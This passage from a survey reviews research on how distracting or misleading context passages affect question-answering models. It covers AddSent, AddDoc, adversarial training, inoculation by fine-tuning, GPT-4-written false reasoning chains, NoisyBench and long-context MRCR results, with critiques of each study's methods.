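In 46 (33%) of the final model's errors on AddSent, the model took its answer from the distractor. Another 88 (64%) were on questions it also got wrong without a distractor. Excluding those 88, the distractor supplied the answer in 46 of about 50 new errors, a share close to the 95.4% that Jiang and Bansal found for their retrained baseline. Training made such errors much rarer, but when the distractor did cause an error, the model still usually took its answer from the added text. Many of the 46 involved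 a changed name, which the antonym signals can't detect, or a badly formed distractor that did answer the question.

### Adversarial training without distractors

In much of machine learning, "adversarial training" means something else. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, added no text. They slightly shifted the vectors that represent the words, in the direction that makes the model's error worse. If **x** stands for the word vectors, y for the right answer and L for the training loss, the shift is

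$$\mathbf{r} = \epsilon\,\frac{\mathbf{g}}{\lVert \mathbf{g}\rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{g} = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L(\mathbf{x}, y)$$

The gradient **g** points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and ε keeps the shift small. The model then trains on both the original and the shifted vectors. Yang, Cui and colleagues did this with BERT. They also used a related method that doesn't need correct answers, so it can use extra, unlabelled questions.

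| F1 | Ordinary SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.4 | 71.1 | 61.0 |
| BERT with shifted vectors | 92.4 | 72.5 | 63.5 |

BERT gained 2.5 points on AddSent, while Wang and Bansal's model gained 34.5 from training on varied distractors. BERT's gain closed about 6% of the gap to a perfect score on AddSent, compared with about 12% on ordinary questions. Yang, Cui and colleagues therefore attributed most of the improvement to better performance on ordinary questions rather than to resistance to distractors.

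This makes sense because training on small shifts remedies oversensitivity, while AddSent tests for the opposite fault, overstability. The shifted examples don't teach the model that "Champ Bowl" is not "Super Bowl".

Yang, Cui and colleagues contrast their result with KAR, a 2018 model that uses WordNet. KAR's ordinary score was 83.5, eight points below BERT's, but its AddOneSent score was 72.3, slightly above BERT's 71.1. As with Wang and Bansal's signals, WordNet may be especially useful here because AddSent also uses it.

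### A gap in the data or a weakness of the model

A few hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model a difficult new skill. If training on that many restores its score, the model could probably do the task already but had not been trained on examples that required it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned this reasoning into a method in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They take a model trained on an original dataset, train it further on a small sample from a harder "challenge" set, and then test it on new examples of both kinds.

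| Score on the challenge set | Score on the original set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original level | Stays the same | The original training data had a gap |
| Stays low | Stays the same | The model has a weakness that exposure doesn't cure |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two datasets contain conflicting patterns |

The clearest cases come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One challenge set adds "and true is true" to the second sentence, which confuses models but doesn't change the correct answer. After training on only 100 of these examples, a 2017 model called ESIM closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on the original test and the challenge set, so it had failed because its training data lacked such sentences. On a set with spelling mistakes, extra training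 barely helped, even for a version of ESIM that reads words letter by letter.

AddSent belongs in the last row of the table. After extra training on 400 challenge examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap, but its score on ordinary SQuAD dropped by about 7%. Liu, Schwartz and Smith suspect that BiDAF learned to discount the last sentence. Wang and Bansal's model learned to do something similar with almost no drop on ordinary SQuAD, perhaps because its training data was mostly ordinary SQuAD, while BiDAF's extra training used only challenge data.

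By the same standard, Min and colleagues' retrained model also belongs in the last row, since its score on the original distractors fell by 8 points. AddDoc's two models with evidence training would fall in the first row. They recovered on the altered test and gained slightly on the original one, which suggests that HotpotQA lacked examples that penalise the shortcut. (Jiang and Bansal used far more altered examples than this method allows, though, so the speed of recovery is unknown.)

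Even a quick and complete recovery can mislead. Another of the challenge sets tests reasoning with numbers, and ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith doubted that it had learned arithmetic so fast, and found that three rules get 82% of the examples right:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradicts".
2. If the second sentence contains either phrase, answer "neither".
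3. If only the first sentence does, answer "implies".

None of the rules uses a number. In this case, the drop in the model's score on the original data was a warning, but a pattern that didn't conflict with that data would cause no such drop.

### Changing the test after training

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, dealt with this by changing one feature of the challenge set between training and testing. They too used inference with numbers, where "lasted more than 7 years" implies "lasted more than 2 years". A model based on BERT scored about 40% at first, not much better than guessing among three labels. After 10,000 training examples it seemed to have learned the task, and with 100,000 it was almost perfect. A researcher using the inoculation method would have concluded that the initial failure came from a gap in the data.

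Rozen and colleagues then trained the model on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Its accuracy stayed below 70% even after training on 20,000 examples, though it did much better on new sentences with numbers from the training range. They suggest that it had mostly memorised which of two particular numbers is larger.

The same approach gave a reassuring result in another experiment, where the model had to learn that "lend Italy some of their land" means the same as "lend some of their land to Italy". Changing the verb between training and testing hardly affected its score, so it had learned something more general than a fact about "lend". But it did worse on long, complicated sentences if it had trained only on simple ones.

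Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested for the position clue by shuffling the sentences of each paragraph. They gave ELECTRA-Small extra training on AddOneSent examples, which they chose in three ways. The third way was to pick "ambiguous" examples, on which the model's F1 varied most from one round of training to the next.

| Extra training | F1, ordinary SQuAD | F1, distractor last | F1, sentences shuffled |
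|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.32 | 71.02 | 69.05 |
| 700 random examples | 84.24 | 81.33 | 73.93 |
| 700 examples with a distractor | 83.32 | 82.13 | 75.73 |
| 500 ambiguous examples | 83.61 | 83.38 | 76.03 |

(The scores in the first row are much higher than those Marcus reports for the same model, because only 728 of the 1,787 examples have a working distractor.)

Training on random examples raised the score by 10.3 points when the distractor came last and by 4.9, less than half as much, when the sentences were shuffled. Training on ambiguous examples raised it by 12.4 and 7.0 points. Shuffling lowered the score by 2.0 points for the model without this training and by 7.4 for the model trained on ambiguous examples. Some of the benefit evidently depends on position, though Chen and Tanrikulu take the gains to mean that it doesn't.

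Even the gains on shuffled paragraphs may be too high. Chen and Tanrikulu took their training examples from the same 1,787 that they used for the test, and they don't mention setting any aside for testing. Shuffling the sentences doesn't change the question or its answer, so a model that had memorized the answer would get it right in both tests.

### Rewards for finding the evidence

Extra training can damage a language model's other abilities. Lee and colleagues trained models in several ways on a large set of questions with distractors, then tested them on eleven datasets, only three of which resemble the tests in this literature. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches a model to reproduce a given answer together with the useful reference text. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. One version rewards only a correct final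 answer. Another also rewards the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, which a second model compares with the true reference.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model, with hard distractors. The first column covers all eleven datasets, the next three cover questions about retrieved documents, and the last two cover competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

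| Training | Average of 11 | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue | AIME25 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 33.1 | 29.0 | 17.5 | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 16.2 | 9.3 | 14.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.5 | 31.8 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Reward for the answer and the evidence | 33.4 | 36.7 | 32.0 | 20.5 | 25.5 | 36.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on every dataset. Lee and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's average score on tests with random documents and with unrelated chat histories, so the decline wasn't specific to hard distractors.

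If a model is rewarded only for its answer, it gets the same reward whether it used the evidence, remembered the answer or guessed correctly. The reward for evidence is meant to prevent this, much as evidence training does in AddDoc. It added 1.9 points to Qwen3-4B's average, and 2.2 and 2.1 points to the averages of the other two models in the study. These gains are consistent, but small compared with Qwen3-4B's gain from the reward for answers.

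The averages are harmonic means, so they depend heavily on the lowest scores. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard distractors from 6.3 to 14.7, but nearly all of this increase comes from one test of tool use, where the score rose from 0.8 to 3.9. If that score had stayed at 0.8, the average would still have been 6.3.

Much of Qwen3-4B's improvement may have little to do with distractors. The full reward raised its AIME25 score by 11.1 points with hard distractors and by 10.1 with random documents. Lee and colleagues also report higher scores without distractors. This is a further benefit, as they say, but it also means that the model may just have become better at solving problems.

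Here too, the training and test distractors may share a recognizable style, because Lee and colleagues generated the hard distractors for training and for the reasoning tests by the same procedure. They checked that the two sets of distractors were not close in meaning, but texts on different subjects can still share a style. For the three test sets about retrieved documents, they used the distractors that came with the original datasets, so familiarity with the training style would help less. On those three, the full reward raised Qwen3-4B's plain average from 26.5 to 29.7.

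Amiraz and colleagues changed the training passages instead of the reward. They fine-tuned language models on strongly distracting passages and report answer accuracy up to 7.5% higher than after fine-tuning on ordinary search results. Both groups of models had trained with irrelevant passages, so the difference reflects the choice of distractors. Their collection also mixes retrieved passages with four kinds of written ones, which gives a model fewer telltale features to learn than a set made by a single method.

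## Old distractor sets and newer language models

Jiang and Bansal built AddDoc for neural networks that had trained on HotpotQA itself and could pick up the dataset's shortcuts along the way. A language model that answers from a prompt has had no such targeted training. Bhuiya and colleagues gave the first 2,000 AddDoc examples to three open models from 2023, with a few solved questions in each prompt, and none of the three lost anything. The scores are F1:

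| Model | Original context | AddDoc | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 50.3 | 51.7 | +1.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.9 | 54.6 | +0.7 |

In 2019, four copies lowered the regularly trained one-hop baseline's EM by 15.65 points, and Jiang and Bansal saw the same trends under F1. The language models' small gains could easily be due to chance. If they are real, it may be because the copies replace original distractors, as Jiang and Bansal describe. A model that ignores the copies would then have an easier context than before.

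Bhuiya and colleagues argue that AddDoc is too weak a test for language models because its copies are isolated. In the Warrier example, the page on Valencia Street Circuit contains the word "headquarters", but neither the question nor Warrier's page leads to it. A model that can even loosely identify which pages belong together can discard it. They therefore don't treat the scores as proof of multi-hop reasoning.

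### Building a complete false chain

Their replacement gives the wrong answer a chain of its own. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. The method works as follows:

1. *Split the question.* People had already divided these HotpotQA questions into parts. The first part here asks which arena hosted the home games, and the second asks how many people the Androscoggin Bank Colisée can seat.
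2. *Find a detail to alter.* Grammar rules identify what the first part asks for ("arena") and leave that alone. They then look for a word that modifies something else, in this case "home".
3. *Replace the detail.* RoBERTa, the 2019 language model, suggests words that could fill the gap. Numerical limits exclude words that are too close in meaning to the original or too unlikely in the sentence. "Home" becomes "playoff". If the detail is a name, GPT-4 invents another name of the same type.
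4. *Blank out the link.* The script removes the name of the real arena from the second part.
5. *Write the paragraphs.* GPT-4 invents an arena for the altered first part, the Maple Leaf Arena, and puts it in the blank. It then invents a capacity of 4,500 and writes an encyclopedia-style paragraph for each part. Its instructions include the true supporting paragraphs and forbid it to contradict them.

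The two new paragraphs replace two ordinary distractors. They link the team to the Maple Leaf Arena and the arena to the wrong answer, 4,500. Only the word "playoff" reveals the mistake. The correct arena is the Colisée, which has 3,677 seats.

The right answer is still correct, because the true page states where the team played its home games. But a playoff game can also be a home game, so the altered word doesn't fully rule out the false arena. Another of their examples, which is less ambiguous, asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving game developed by Bally Midway. The false chain describes a 1983 game by Atari that was remade by a "Jonathan Fields". GPT-4 correctly answered Adam Dawes without the false chain, but answered Jonathan Fields when it was added.

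*Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) separates these two cases by requiring that a distractor differ from the evidence on a point the question already fixes. If a question asks about the 2018 revision of a technical standard, a document on the 2006 version qualifies. Bally Midway and Atari meet the rule in the same way, while "home" and "playoff" meet it only in part. The rule also allows some contradictions. If a question asks how many teams qualified for the 2026 World Cup "according to FIFA's official statistics", a sports blog with the wrong number is acceptable because the question names the source to trust.

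### How people and models did

Bhuiya and colleagues read samples of their paragraphs and found few contradictions. They also gave 49 questions to five people, who answered 70.6% correctly on average. Scoring by the group's votes gave 84.6%, and at least one person was right on 95.9% of the questions. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the false paragraphs are no problem for people.

The average participant missed nearly three in ten questions, despite choosing among four or five options and seeing only the relevant sentences. The study cannot establish how many of these errors the false paragraphs caused, because nobody answered the questions without them. Some answers were marked wrong because the participant reported a contradiction. Two of the five people reported a contradiction in each of five questions, but Bhuiya and colleagues found a real one in only one of those questions.

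All the models lost a substantial part of their score. These F1 scores combine examples with two and four false paragraphs:

| Model | Before | After | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 12.0 | 26% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 19.7 | 29% |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 14.5 | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24.4 | 32% |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 | 19.8 | 24% |

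GPT-4's score fell 14 points when it was given four false paragraphs, even though GPT-4 had written them. The model that writes the distractors therefore doesn't have to be stronger than the model being tested.

Changing the prompt helped little. Taking the most common of several answers from each of the two Llama models raised their scores with false paragraphs by 3.5 and 1.6 points. A prompt from earlier work on irrelevant text raised the smaller model's score by 1.1 points and lowered the larger one's by 4.6.

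### Isolation explains only part of the difference

The same Llama and Mixtral models lost no points on AddDoc and 12 to 20 points on this test, but the two tests differ in more than their distractors. Before distractors were added, Mixtral scored 58.0 in the AddDoc retest and 68.1 in this test, and Llama-2-70B scored 53.9 and 67.7. The tests used different questions and apparently different prompts. The models reasoned in steps in this test but seem to have answered directly in the AddDoc retest.

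Two variations within the main experiment give a better idea of how much the chain matters. In one, the false paragraphs come from different false chains, so they don't connect. In the other, every false paragraph answers only the second part of a question, for example by giving the capacity of an invented arena. The table shows the F1 points lost:

| Model | Linked paragraphs | Unlinked paragraphs | Second part only |
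|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 15.2 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 21.1 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 15.6 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.8 | 25.2 | 16.1 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 17.6 | 23.3 | 23.7 |

Linking the false paragraphs roughly doubled the drop in score for Llama-2-13B but added only three or four points to it for Mixtral and Llama-2-70B. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse without the link, and Longformer also lost more to unlinked paragraphs. Longformer was the only model that did worse when every false paragraph answered the second part of the question than on the other examples combined. Bhuiya and colleagues take this as a sign that models trained on HotpotQA tend to rely on matching words.

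The last column is the most important for AddDoc because its paragraphs are just as unrelated to the question. A paragraph about the seats in an invented arena has no more connection to the Maineiacs than the Valencia Street Circuit page has to Sachin Warrier. Such paragraphs still lowered the four language models' scores by 8 to 16 points, so isolation can't be the only reason that AddDoc didn't lower them. Another reason may be that AddDoc's text is implausible. Its page on Valencia Street Circuit is nonsense, while GPT-4 writes natural text about an arena that could exist. Giving AddDoc's copies sensible titles, with everything else unchanged, would show how much this matters.

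### Old failures cited as current ones

If a test from 2019 could lose its effect on models from 2023, its original results are poor evidence about those models. Bowman found researchers making this kind of inference from AddSent. In one example, an article from 2020 cites Jia and Liang in support of a claim about "current deep learning systems". But Jia and Liang had tested networks that learned to read from SQuAD alone. Since then, researchers had switched to models like BERT, which first learn from large amounts of ordinary text. Bowman compares F1 scores across the change:

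| Model | Year | SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet Ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

The shortfall from a perfect score halved in two years, from 61 to 31 points on AddSent and from 50 to 23 on AddOneSent. Most of the improvement came with BERT. The ordinary SQuAD score rose by only 8 points over the same period, so the newer models had become harder to mislead as well as better in general.

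But the weakness had not disappeared by 2019. XLNet-Base still lost 22% of its ordinary score on AddSent, compared with 51% for ReasoNet. On AddOneSent it scored 12 points below the people Jia and Liang had tested, while the gap on ordinary SQuAD was less than 4 points. The table supports Bowman's claim that nobody should assume newer systems fail as often or in the same way as older ones, but it doesn't show that they have stopped failing.

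Part of the problem is that careful analysis takes time. Bowman sampled ten 2021 conference papers that analysed language models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. When analysis lags like this, someone reading the literature will compare the newest systems' successes with older systems' failures. The difference can be extreme. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance and its successor DeBERTa scored 96%.

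Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it. AddDoc's main result comes from a network from 2018 or 2019 that is much weaker than the best available, and the test was designed to trick that network or one like it. The models in Bhuiya and colleagues' study are newer, but by late 2026 they too, including GPT-4, are much weaker than the best available.

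### Which tests select for failure

The last part of that rule comes from Bowman's other argument, that an absolute score means nothing on a test made up only of a model's failures. Models similar to the target will also score badly on it, whatever their ability. Few distractor tests go that far, but several use a model's behaviour to choose part of their content:

| Test | What the target model's behaviour determines | Does the objection apply? |
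|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA questions that a single-paragraph model got wrong | Which questions stay in the test | Fully, for that model |
| AddAny | Every added word | Largely |
| AddSent | Which of up to five sentences counts | Partly |
| Min and colleagues' retrieved paragraphs | Which eight paragraphs serve as distractors | Partly |
| AddOneSent and AddDoc | Nothing | No |
| Bhuiya and colleagues' false chains | Nothing | No |

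In the rows marked "partly", the builders keep questions that the model still answers correctly, so a good score remains possible. The selection still makes the loss larger than it would be with ordinary distractors. Hong and colleagues measured this effect using sentences that they added to medical questions and had also chosen for strength. Each of two selection steps lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by 3.5 to 6.1 points, compared with picking at random from the same candidates. When the added sentence came last, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 20 points, so selection could account for a third or more of the loss.

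Hong and colleagues also found that distractors most often changed the answer when the model was already uncertain between the right option and the one the distractor suggested. Selecting for failure therefore tends to pick out questions on which the model was uncertain even without the distractor. Bowman treats comparisons between models on such tests as a separate question, and they can still be informative if neither model was used in the selection.

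### NoisyBench and the reasoning models of 2025

Lee and colleagues tested more recent models in January 2026 with their NoisyBench benchmark. It contains 2,766 questions from eleven datasets and has four conditions: no distractors, random documents, unrelated chat histories and hard distractors. The added text is usually more than 12,000 tokens long, so the random documents are a rough check on the effect of length.

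The dataset closest to HotpotQA is MuSiQue, whose multi-hop questions come with their own distractors. Lee and colleagues used these as the hard distractors, so the lowest scores below are from a test close to the ordinary MuSiQue, and the "no distractors" scores are from an easier version.

| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Hard distractors | Lost to hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
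| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 49.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 12.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 | 51.9 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best score without distractors. Hard distractors cut its score by half, but random documents barely affected it. DeepSeek-R1's score fell about as much with random documents as with hard distractors.

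These numbers are not comparable with exact match. For datasets that don't specify otherwise, which presumably include MuSiQue, Lee and colleagues report *pass@8*, the chance that at least one of eight answers is right. If a model gives n answers to a question and c of them are right, the score for that question with k attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@8 counts a question as correct if any of eight answers is correct, whereas AddSent counts the worst answer. A model with a 25% chance of being right on each attempt at every question would score about 90% on pass@8, since the chance of eight misses is 0.75⁸, or 10%. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 37.4, so it failed all eight attempts on most questions, which is hard to explain by occasional errors.

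DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost far less than the other five models. This may be a real difference between the models, or it may come from a difference in setup, because these were the only two that Lee and colleagues ran through Together AI, an online service. They ran the Gemini models through Google's own service and the other three on their own machines. On MultihopRAG, another set of questions about retrieved documents, the two models run through Together AI again lost less, 5 to 7 points compared with 37 to 51 for the other five. But on a third such set, SealQA, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost about 20 points each, while the two Gemini models lost 2 and 5.

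Lee and colleagues also report conflicting scores for the untrained Qwen3-30B model, and this discrepancy is harder to explain. On MuSiQue with hard distractors, the model scores 46.5 in the table of training results but 22.2 in the main comparison. On MultihopRAG, it scores 61.0 in one table and 28.0 in the other. Their description names the same model for both experiments. Hard distractors clearly did harm, but the size of the losses is uncertain until someone explains the gap.

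### Checking the generated distractors

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote distractors for the datasets that had none. A language model then checked each distractor, first for whether it left the question unchanged and then for whether it contained or implied the right answer. The study reports no human check.

The distractors are long documents, but the instructions for the checks would also better suit the wrong choices in a multiple-choice test. They use the term "incorrect option" for the distractor, and one criterion is whether it is of the same type as the answer, so that a date goes with a date. Lee and colleagues also describe the documents for GPQA, the science questions, inconsistently, as "conflicting" in one place and irrelevant in another. If any do conflict with the facts in a question, they aren't valid distractors.

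Keeping distractors valid is especially hard in BBQ, a test for social bias, because many of its questions have no answer in the text and a model should say so. One asks which of two people, a lawyer or a bartender, did very well in high school, given only that they were talking about their jobs. An added passage about the two people could supply the missing information and make "cannot answer" wrong. One published distractor continues a story in which store security are talking to a bartender and a psychologist, adding that a device has vanished from a display case. It is valid only if it gives no hint about who took the device.

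Lee and colleagues use BBQ to argue that even random text can make models behave badly. Their text attributes two large drops to random distractors, but their table lists the low scores under hard ones:

| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 33.7 |

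In the table, random text lowered these two models' scores by between 4 and 10 points, not 34 and 59. The table supports the claim better for the small Qwen3-4B, whose score fell from 82.0 to 54.0 with random documents.

The headline drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models needs a similar correction. That figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the lowest average even without distractors, and it depends on using harmonic means. With arithmetic means, that model's score falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's falls by 29%.

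### Longer reasoning with distractors present

All seven models in NoisyBench write out their reasoning before they answer. Lee and colleagues collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With hard distractors, the longer answers were less accurate on every dataset they examined. Without distractors, longer reasoning helped on some datasets, including MuSiQue.

They warn that more reasoning can make performance worse, but the distractor may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. Their results fit this explanation, because models wrote more when a distractor resembled the question more closely, but not when it was merely longer. Comparing results with reasoning switched on and off is a more direct test. In Hong and colleagues' medical test, reasoning made Qwen3-8B much more accurate with a distractor present.

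Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the losses from distractors generally shrank with size, but the two largest models did about equally well.

### Near-identical passages and the models of 2026

Researchers still use the old datasets to test newer models, now with much longer texts. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes a Stanford University leaderboard with inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Two of its five tasks use questions from SQuAD and HotpotQA. A third, OpenAI-MRCR, resembles AddDoc more closely in that its distractors are nearly identical to the evidence.

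LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a test in which a model reads a long artificial conversation where a user makes the same request several times, and then has to retrieve one particular response. In the eight-needle version, for example, the user might ask for eight poems on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the third. The other seven poems match the request in everything except their place in the order, but they are valid distractors because the question specifies which poem to reproduce. A model that found all eight and picked one at random would be correct an eighth of the time.

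In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) called the eight-needle test the most stringent of its kind and found large differences between models that all accept a million tokens. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six months later, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for that model and its predecessor:

| Model | Length of the conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1M tokens | 24.5% |
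| GPT-5.4 | 512K–1M tokens | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1M tokens | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512K–1M tokens | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512K–1M tokens | 96.3% |

Between 256K and 512K tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI reports each model's best score across reasoning-effort levels and gives no figures for the Claude or Gemini models of the time, so the table is more useful for tracking progress across OpenAI's models than for comparing companies. Scores in OpenAI's series at the longest lengths rose from 37% to 96% in half a year.

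Results from 2025 should already be cited with their year, because newer models can perform differently. Chroma concluded in 2025 that performance becomes less reliable as the input grows. GPT-6 Astra shows little of that decline, at least on this test. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that OpenAI may have overcome one of the long-standing problems with long contexts.

One way a model could arrive at "Delhi" in the Warrier example is by identifying the right company but reading the city from a nearly identical page. The improvement is relevant to this error, since GPT-6 Astra can evidently keep near-copies apart over very long texts. But an MRCR question states which copy to find, whereas in a HotpotQA question the model must work out from another document that the company is Tata Consultancy Services. MRCR doesn't test that step, so a high score can't predict how the model would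 do on Bhuiya and colleagues' false chains.
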